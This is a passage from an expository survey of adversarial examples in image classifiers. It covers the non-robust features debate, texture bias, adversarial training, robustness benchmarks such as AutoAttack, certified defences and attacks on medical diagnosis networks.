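| Pictures filtered by the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Pictures filtered by an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at the smaller perturbation budget from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the fragility of ordinary networks can't come entirely from their design or training procedure.

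Later tests make the gain look less impressive. Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that networks trained on filtered pictures have only limited robustness against AutoAttack, a standard group of strong attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment with L∞ budgets. Their network was 42.2% accurate at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network was still 61.6% accurate. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.7 on these small images, so this test was much harsher than the original.

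Crawford and colleagues then used the new network itself as a filter. The resulting pictures looked more like an ordinary network's than a robust one's. The new network had apparently built non-robust features from pictures that were meant to contain none.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

In the other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, only non-robust features are a reliable guide to the correct label. They used an ordinary network to run a targeted PGD attack on every training photograph, then relabelled each photograph with the attack's target. In one version the target was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so they perturbed every deer towards "dog" and labelled it "dog".

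They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into nine groups such as "cat" and "bird". They limited the L2 norm of the change to each image to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet. Spread evenly over the image, either limit comes to about 2/255 per pixel value, the same as the limit in the guacamole attack. The photographs looked unchanged, so the new training sets would look mislabelled to a person. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered test photographs, scoring the answers against the correct labels.

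| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network trained on the next-class labels got 43.7% of test photographs right, more than four times the rate of guessing, although its training set contained no dog labelled "dog". A person who learned from the same labels would conclude that animals with antlers are called dogs, and would get every test photograph wrong. The perturbations were the only link between the training pictures labelled "dog" and real dogs. Since the network recognised many real dogs, part of what the attack added must also be present in ordinary photographs of dogs.

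This may explain why the guacamole perturbation doesn't look green and mushy. Photographs of guacamole may share faint patterns that predict the label as well as the color does, and the attack can add those patterns instead.

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than the ImageNet ones because dogs make up 118 of the 203 classes in Restricted ImageNet. If the test set has equal numbers of images from each original class, 58% of them show dogs. A classifier that always answered "dog" would then score nearly as well as the network trained on next-class labels, though those labels are unlikely to have taught the network to do that.

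### Features or bugs

Robust features could have leaked into the random-label pictures. A small perturbation can make a cat very slightly more dog-like, and when labels are random, no stronger visible signal counteracts this. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the CIFAR-10 version using only ten features that provably resist small changes, and it scored 23.5% on the test set, against 10% for guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. With next-class labels, the same features gave 6.8%, worse than guessing, so leakage doesn't explain the next-class result.

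*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the perturbations aren't needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on those unaltered, mislabelled photographs was 49.7% accurate on the test set. Wallace's explanation is that a network's mistakes contain information about what it has learned. If it labels a horse on grass a frog, for example, another network can learn from that mistake to associate green backgrounds with frogs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this restates their own hypothesis, because a network can pass on useful features only if it has them.

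In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious difficulty by building adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features. The attack raises the target's probability in one CIFAR-10 network while raising the correct label's probability in ten others trained from different random starting weights. A pattern that genuinely predicts the target would probably affect the other ten too, so the attack has to exploit weaknesses specific to the one network. Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment with these examples, using a budget of 8/255.

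| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Network trained on the examples: correct label | Network trained on the examples: next-class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned to go by the visible animal, as a person would have, and called most deer dogs. Even with ordinary PGD, its answers followed the visible animal more often than the perturbation. With an L2 budget of 2.5, they followed the perturbation more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%, so which one the network follows more depends on the attack.

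Nakkiran also produced fragility from data with no non-robust features. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabeled. With black coded as −1 and white as +1, a simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But once a network had been trained to fit nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data. Overfitting is enough to cause this kind of fragility, much as Tanay and Griffin argued for linear classifiers.

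Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not remove the problem. That is a fair reading of their experiments, though the paper's title implies a broader claim.

Crawford and colleagues estimated how common the two kinds are by training four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from new random starting weights. They counted an adversarial example as a bug if it hardly changed the copies' outputs. By their loosest threshold, 64% of successful adversarial examples were bugs at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. They also reproduced the relabelling results, with 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for next-class labels.

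The guacamole attack's budget of 2/255 falls in the range where both kinds were common, although that range comes from CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller. Random crops, small rotations and color shifts returned about 86% of deliberately non-transferable examples to their original label, while ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept the target label 95% of the time. The guacamole cat went back to "tabby cat" when rotated, which makes it look more like a bug, but a single picture is weak evidence.

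Non-robust features, even when useful, may serve only a narrow purpose. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures filtered for either robust or non-robust features, using methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. Accuracy with robust features was at least 79% of the accuracy with natural photographs, but with non-robust features it fell as low as 31%. This ties non-robust features closely to training on labels, which is how ImageNet classifiers learn.

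Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose instead that the cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has numbers by making the features share them. An attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a false signal for one class. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 numbers, those with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For ImageNet networks they had only an indirect measure of superposition and no way to change it directly, so the causal claim rests on the toy networks. Their account also fits the relabelling result, since the perturbations would contain mixtures of features that the network uses.

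### Invisible cues in ordinary photographs

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect of non-robust features by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on all 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation photographs. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0%, which they attribute to non-robust features that help, and only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3%, which they attribute to non-robust features that mislead. The difference, 5.7 percentage points, is the accuracy gained by allowing the network to use these features.

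Removing fine detail from the misleading photographs raised the ordinary network's accuracy on them from zero to 31.8%. Part of this gain comes from how the group was chosen, since accuracy that starts at zero can only rise. When 2% was cropped from the edges, about a third of the photographs also left the group, but others replaced them, so its size barely changed. Many of these photographs may be borderline cases, where almost any small change can alter the network's answer.

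### Elephant skin on a cat

Some of the clues that separate networks from people are visible, such as texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three labels.

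"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested people and four ImageNet networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The objects came from 16 everyday categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

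Small patches of texture are often enough to identify the object in an ImageNet photograph. A network that could only combine evidence from 9 × 9 pixel patches, which are too small to show an animal's shape, had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless for classification by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore comes from the training pictures and can be changed without redesigning the network.

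The shape-trained network also classified images with noise, altered contrast and most other distortions more accurately, though it did worse on blurred ones. None of these distortions came from an attacker following the network's gradient, so the tests don't show that a preference for shape makes a network resistant to attack. There is reason to doubt that it does. Training with random noise did little to protect Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier from attack. Attackers can also fool networks trained on handwritten digits, which differ in shape and have almost no texture, though this takes larger changes. The texture of elephant skin is plainly visible and survives small perturbations, so a network can rely on texture without relying on non-robust features.

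### ImageNet models and other classifiers

Several features make ImageNet models easier to attack. Many of their 1,000 classes are similar, such as the dog breeds, so an untargeted attack has many close alternatives to push a picture into. Their images are also large, and networks tend to be easier to fool at higher resolution. Anyone can download the weights of many ImageNet models, which doesn't make the models more fragile but does allow a white-box attack without breaking into anything.

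None of these is necessary for adversarial examples. The relabelling experiment also works on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures and few classes. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated it on five collections of medical images, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, with networks never trained on ImageNet. The random-label version gave 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. These figures average the accuracy over classes, so a common class can't inflate them. Perturbations of up to 4/255 reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks to practically zero. So a medical classifier can learn non-robust features from its own training images, without any ImageNet training.

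High test accuracy is also weak evidence that a classifier is robust, whatever the images. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, took a network that read house numbers with 92.0% accuracy and edited its first layer to respond strongly to 32 directions in which the training photographs barely vary. Its accuracy did not change, but the median L2 size of a perturbation that fooled it fell from 1.5 to 0.067.

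### People shown perturbed pictures briefly

If networks and people share some features, perturbations that exploit those features should affect people too. Elsayed and colleagues designed their experiment with 38 volunteers to maximize the chance of seeing this effect. They computed each perturbation on ten ImageNet networks at once, which favors patterns that many networks respond to. They also gave each network a layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The perturbation budget was 32/255, sixteen times that of the guacamole attack.

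Each volunteer looked at a cross on a screen, saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds and then flashes of random static, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures were clean, some had the adversarial perturbation, and others had the same perturbation turned upside down, which adds the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used to build the attack, the perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

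The table gives the number of people who were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on each kind of control. Many people took part in more than one task.

| Task | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than with upside-down perturbation | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 29 | 22 | 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 | 23 | 32 |

The effect is modest in the fairer comparison, which is with upside-down perturbations. About two-thirds of the results went the predicted way, compared with about half expected by chance. Averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

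In another test, both answer choices were wrong. For example, volunteers saw an airplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40/255, and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three tasks, they chose the attacker's target more often than expected by chance. Poor picture quality can't explain this result, because it would not favor one wrong answer over the other.

Some of the patterns that sway networks also sway people who see an image only briefly. The perturbations often broke up edges or altered textures, which people also use. The experiment provides much less evidence about the faint patterns in the guacamole cat, because its perturbations were large enough to see and had to work on ten networks.

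People can also detect signs of the wrong label in an adversarial image without being fooled by it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people had to guess which label a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly well above chance, so the images very probably contained something that people associate with the computer's answer.

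## What training against attacks changes

Adversarial training computes the loss on photographs that an attack has just altered. Ordinary training uses unaltered photographs and does nothing to keep a decision boundary from passing close to them. Most other early defences failed, and *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) judged adversarial training, the simplest defence, to be the most effective.

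### The attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues wrote the attack and the defence as a single problem:

min over θ of 𝔼 [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a picture with label y, and δ is the perturbation. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer finds weights that keep the average of those worst losses low.

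The two-pixel classifiers from the discussion of tilted boundaries illustrate the difference this makes. The upright one had weights of 1 and 0, the tilted one had weights of 1 and 30, and both gave the light picture a score of 0.30. If that score is the logit of "light" minus the logit of "dark", the ordinary loss is 0.55 for both, so it favors neither. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can lower the upright score by 0.05 and the tilted score by 1.55. This raises the losses to 0.58 and 1.50, and gradient descent on the attacked picture shrinks the weight of 30.

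Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. One training step on ImageNet typically goes like this:

1. Load a batch of labelled photographs and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run an untargeted PGD attack on each photograph, often with three sign steps and a budget of 4/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, using their original labels.
4. Backpropagate that loss to the weights and move each weight a little to lower it.

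The program then discards the altered photographs, because they were computed from the old weights. For the next batch, it runs a new attack on the updated network.

Adversarial training with a weak attack produces a weak defence. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied adversarial training to ImageNet and obtained networks that resisted single-step attacks. Some of these networks were more accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean ones, even though the perturbations were meant to make pictures harder to classify. They called the cause label leaking. The attack used the true label to compute each perturbation, so the perturbation contained information about the label, and the networks learned to use it.

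### What it costs to train this way

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, which is nearly as much work as an ordinary training step. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that the usual ten-step attack makes a training step take nine times as much computation. The figure is probably below eleven, the total for ten attack steps and one training step, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. For whole training runs, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times the ordinary computation. Researchers often use three attack steps instead of ten on ImageNet to reduce computing time, as in *Generalist++* (2025).

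Wang and colleagues reduced the computation further by splitting training into two stages. The long first stage uses shrunken pictures and a one-step attack, and the short second stage uses full-size pictures and a three-step attack. On a mid-sized network, shrinking the pictures from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

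With these savings, they trained a network of about a billion weights on 1.3 billion captioned web pictures. Training took about 15 times as much computation as it had for the previous best network. They estimated that the same training with full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout would have taken more than 300 times as much.

### Results on ImageNet

The standard ImageNet test allows changes of up to 4/255, twice the limit used in the guacamole attack, and counts any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

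| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 76.5% | 0% |
| Swin-B, 2022 | adversarial | 74.4% | 38.6% |
| Swin-L with MeanSparse, 2024 | adversarial | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ViT-H/14, 2024 | adversarial, with web pictures | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14, 2024 | adversarial, with web pictures | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The first row shows the ordinary network whose class regions Salvatore and colleagues measured. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) presented the second as a record. The third was the most robust ImageNet network on the RobustBench leaderboard when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026 for *VanillaBench* (2026). The newest entry there dated from 2024. Wang and colleagues trained the last two on web pictures. In June 2026, Malik, Naseer and Khan still used robust networks from the same family to read images for chatbots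 in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026).

The best of these networks still labels about seven in ten photographs correctly, while the ordinary ResNet-50 gets none right. Ordinary networks fail at budgets far below 4/255. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, fell from 71.9% to 7.8% at a budget of 0.001, a quarter of the smallest step an image file can store, and to zero at the next budget tested.

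Some of the protection extends to attacks that weren't used in training. The network with 71.0% accuracy was trained only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but it was 70.4% accurate against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 2. It was 46.7% accurate against attacks that could change a few pixels by a large amount, as long as the sum of all the pixel changes was at most 75.

### How robust accuracy is measured and mismeasured

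Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers report the share it labels correctly under the attacks they tried. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

A defence can also stop PGD without moving the decision boundary. Suppose someone multiplies the logits of the three-class network by 100, from 4, 2 and 0 to 400, 200 and 0. The largest logit is still the largest, so every picture keeps its label and every existing adversarial example still works. But the probability of "tabby cat" is now within about 10⁻⁸⁷ of 1, and a computer rounds it to 1. The slope of the loss for that logit is the probability minus 1, which is now zero, and the other slopes round to zero too. PGD has no direction to follow, so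 it stays where it started, and the evaluator records the picture as robust. Researchers call this gradient masking.

AutoAttack, the group of attacks behind the RobustBench scores, makes such mistakes less likely. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- an untargeted version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss
- a targeted version that uses a ratio of differences between logits
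- a targeted attack called Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary
- Square Attack, a black-box method that makes random changes and needs no gradient

A classifier counts as robust on a picture only if all four attacks fail. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the ratio used in the second attack, and hiding the gradient doesn't affect the fourth. The attacks' settings are fixed, so an evaluator can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size.

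Several published defences did very badly on this test. A late-2020 edition of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An undefended network had 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A defence presented at a major conference in 2019, which restricted the network's internal representations, scored 89.2% and 0.28%. Another, presented in 2020, penalized certain patterns in the input gradient and scored 93.8% and 0.26%. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 had 44.0% robust accuracy on the same list.

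The choice of strong attack matters much less for networks that are truly robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet networks under both AutoAttack and 100-step PGD at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. AutoAttack can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, because it uses the same four attacks on every network. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and Carlini's evaluation guidelines recommend designing such attacks.

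Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether the course of a PGD attack reveals how robust a network is. The experiment used three copies of a small network, trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One copy was trained normally and the other two were trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, which are large, although the pictures are simple.

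| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.1 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.24% |

Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps. The curves for the two adversarially trained networks were nearly the same, with final average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss curve does not reliably indicate robustness.

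The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1 and the 60-point gap in accuracy appeared at 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks' robust accuracies were only 2.3 points apart, so we would expect similar loss curves. The table is more useful because it shows that the network trained at 0.1 lost most of its protection when the budget doubled, so a robust accuracy means little without the budget used to measure it.

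### Defences with a guarantee, and one without

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common label. RobustBench's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, cites the 2019 version by Cohen and colleagues as an example of a provable defence. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, get the winning label, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

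σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the theorem about spheres. The proof works because a small change to the picture barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the winning label keeps its majority.

With σ at 0.25 and p at 0.99, the guarantee covers perturbations up to an L2 size of 0.58. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 pixel picture by 4/255 gives an L2 size of about 6.1, so the guarantee covers only about a tenth of the distance an attacker could move in the standard test. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the copies harder to classify. The classifier also estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

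Diffusion purification cleans the picture before classification. The defender adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to produce a clean version. By itself, this doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the attack and average over its randomness, much as Athalye averaged over rotations.

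Malik and colleagues found that other random alterations, applied to a picture just before a chatbot read it, raised the chatbot's performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of robust models. Their attacker had the chatbot's weights but did not know about the alterations, so the result may not hold against an attacker who does.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually do worse on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared the 30 ImageNet networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same designs. The RobustBench networks were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average, ranging from 20.5 points worse to 0.4 points better. Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published figures, so differences in training recipes may account for part of the gap.

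The mistakes under attack come from two sources, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack within the budget to change the answer. The network with 71.0% accuracy under attack has a robust error of 29.0%, made up of 16.1% natural error and 12.9% boundary error. The ordinary ResNet-50 has 23.5% natural error and 76.5% boundary error. The training method TRADES lets the trainer choose how much natural error to accept to reduce boundary error.

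In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that training against attacks may unavoidably reduce ordinary accuracy, because the features that give the highest ordinary accuracy differ from those that survive an attack. They illustrate this with an invented task in which each picture is labelled +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label on 95% of pictures. There are also 10,000 faint features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single faint feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of their average is right 99.9% of the time.

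An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can turn an average of +0.03 into −0.03. The classifier that uses the faint features is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of pictures with or without the attack. Robustness lowers accuracy on unattacked pictures by five percentage points here. Neither more data nor a more complicated classifier can recover this loss, because the attacked faint features look exactly like those of the other class.

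This may not be true of photographs. The closest pair from different classes that Yang and colleagues found in Restricted ImageNet was 0.180 apart in L∞ distance. Changing both pictures by 4/255 closes only about 0.031 of that gap, so an attacker limited to changes of this size can't make one photograph in the collection look exactly like one from another class. Part of the accuracy lost on ImageNet may therefore come from the limits of current training.

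Wang and colleagues' results support this. Their mid-sized network trained only on ImageNet had a clean accuracy of 73.4% and an accuracy of 53.0% under a 20-step PGD attack. A larger network also trained on web pictures reached 83.3% and 68.2%. But at a fixed size, there was still a trade-off between the two. Using one attack step instead of three in the final stage of training raised clean accuracy from 73.0% to 75.0% but lowered robust accuracy from 52.5% to 50.6%.

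The complexity of the classifier could also matter. Nakkiran found a task in which any linear classifier with low ordinary error must have high robust error, according to *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026). Nakkiran took this as a sign that robust classifiers have to be more complex. Morris and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, classifiers that can divide image space in any way.

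They compare two rules for a two-class problem. The Bayes classifier gives every picture its more likely label, which produces the fewest possible ordinary mistakes. The robust rule produces the fewest mistakes under attack at budget ε. The distance between them is the farthest that any point in one rule's region for a class lies from the other rule's region for that class. Within any bounded part of image space,

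- the distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners
- the distance is at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth

Halving the budget ε therefore halves the limit for a smooth boundary and lowers it by 29% for one with corners. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray used ε to the power of 1/(d + 2), where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, that term equals 0.999, so the old bound was barely lower than at a budget of 1.

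The new bounds rely on assumptions that make them hard to apply to real networks. They require every possible picture to have some probability of occurring, and one class to become more likely than the other at a steady rate near the boundary. The constants in the bounds are unknown for photographs, and in the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. The bounds also limit how far the boundary moves, but the number of mislabelled photographs depends on how many lie between its old and new positions.

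For a rule learned from a finite training set, the theorem also assumes that both classes are possible everywhere in the region studied, so every picture would sometimes be a cat and sometimes a dog. It also requires at least about (1/ε)^(1.5d) training pictures, which is more than 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The bounds are good evidence against a general law that robustness to small perturbations must greatly reduce accuracy, but they can't be used to predict how much accuracy will be lost on ImageNet.

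### Robust networks and human categories

Adversarial training makes networks more like people in some ways. The class regions of robust networks have fewer dimensions, and gradient ascent on some of them produces recognizable animals. Attacks computed on a robust network are also better at fooling people. According to "Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies", people may fail to work out the original category of such pictures even with extra time. The original label may then no longer be right, so a network that changes its answer isn't clearly making a mistake.

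Reznik and colleagues tested the resemblance with pictures designed to make two robust networks disagree. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3%. For each picture, they chose two of the networks and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". A search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator until one network favored "lion" and the other "golden retriever". The search did not use gradients, so gradient masking could not distort its results. It produced 1,008 pictures, all containing object-like shapes.

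Sixty people each saw 168 of the pictures, with no time limit, and chose between the two labels. Ten people judged each picture. On pictures made so that two networks would disagree, a network's label matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other nine people matched that person's choice between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

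The average over the four networks is 50% by design, because a person who agrees with one of the two networks must disagree with the other. The figures near 50% therefore show that no network matched people's choices much more often than the others. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network matched between 85.5% and 87.9% of them.

The fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The best of the 17 reached 73.2%. Networks with higher accuracy under PGD did not reliably agree with people more often.

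All the networks compared were robust, so these results don't show whether ordinary networks would have done worse. Reznik and colleagues describe earlier work on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 in which people were shown pictures that an ordinary and a robust network classified differently, and tended to agree with the robust one. The two findings are compatible because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of its training photographs. The generated pictures could lie far outside that distance, where the training gives no direct guidance about which animal a picture shows.

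## Attacking a yes-or-no medical diagnosis

Software that reads medical scans is often an ImageNet network with a new last layer. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that nearly all of the most successful published systems came from a handful of ImageNet models. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) write in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* that reusing ImageNet models is common because it has improved results and shortened training in several medical applications. Many of these classifiers have only two possible answers, such as diseased or healthy.

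### From a thousand classes to two

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, meaning they trained it further on a new task. They first replaced its last layer, which computes the 1,000 class scores, with a layer of 128 units followed by a layer with one unit per diagnosis. They then trained the network for 300 passes through a set of medical images, each 224 × 224 pixels. The new layers are small, so about 99% of the network's weights start at the values they had after training on everyday photographs.

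A two-class network has two logits, and the softmax formula depends only on the difference between them. A single number therefore describes the network's answer. If p is the probability of disease, this number is the log-odds:

s = z(diseased) − z(healthy) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

It is positive when the network answers "diseased", negative when it answers "healthy", and zero on the decision boundary.

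This single number is also why untargeted and targeted attacks on such a network are the same. To pass off a diseased scan as healthy, an attacker has to lower s, either by raising the loss on "diseased" or by lowering the loss on "healthy". If PGD uses sign steps and the same starting point, both attacks change the pixels identically.

In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) altered retinal photographs, by at most 0.02 per pixel value, until a vision transformer computed nearly the same internal numbers for each one as for a photograph with a different label. On a two-class task, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 27.0%, and the other 73.0% of the altered photographs received the attack's target label. On a task with five grades of disease, the network graded 5.0% correctly and gave 73.9% the target grade, so about a fifth received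 a grade that was neither the correct one nor the target. Raising the limit to 0.10 left the two-class accuracy at 27.0%. The researchers attributed the attack's remaining failures mainly to the classifier's own errors, so the 27.0% isn't a sign of partial robustness.

### The distance to the boundary

Treating s as linear near the scan, as the fast gradient sign method does with the loss, a budget of ε can change it by at most ε‖g‖₁, where g is the input gradient of s. The boundary is where s reaches zero, so the L∞ distance to it is about

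|s| / ‖g‖₁

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula and applies it repeatedly, because a real network's score isn't linear. Each step computes the gradient at the current image, then moves the image to where the boundary would be if the score were linear. The steps repeat until the label changes.

Suppose a network gives a scan a 96% probability of disease, which is a log-odds of ln(0.96/0.04), or 3.18. The scan has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If the attacker can change each value by at most 1/255, crossing the boundary requires ‖g‖₁ to be at least 3.18 × 255, or about 810, which is an average gradient size of 0.0054 per value. With a gradient of that size, changing one value from black to white would lower the disease probability only from 96% to about 95.98%.

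Each pixel in a greyscale X-ray has the same value in all three color channels. An attacker who has to keep the image grey can therefore change only 50,176 values, and their gradients need to average 0.016.

High confidence offers little protection. At 99.9% confidence, the log-odds are 6.91, so with the same gradient the boundary is only about twice as far away as at 96%. Multiplying both logits by ten would raise the confidence to nearly 100% without moving the boundary.

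With more than two classes, the image has a boundary with each of the other classes, and an untargeted attacker only has to reach the nearest. If c is the current label, the distance is about

min over k ≠ c of |zₖ − z_c| / ‖∇zₖ − ∇z_c‖₁

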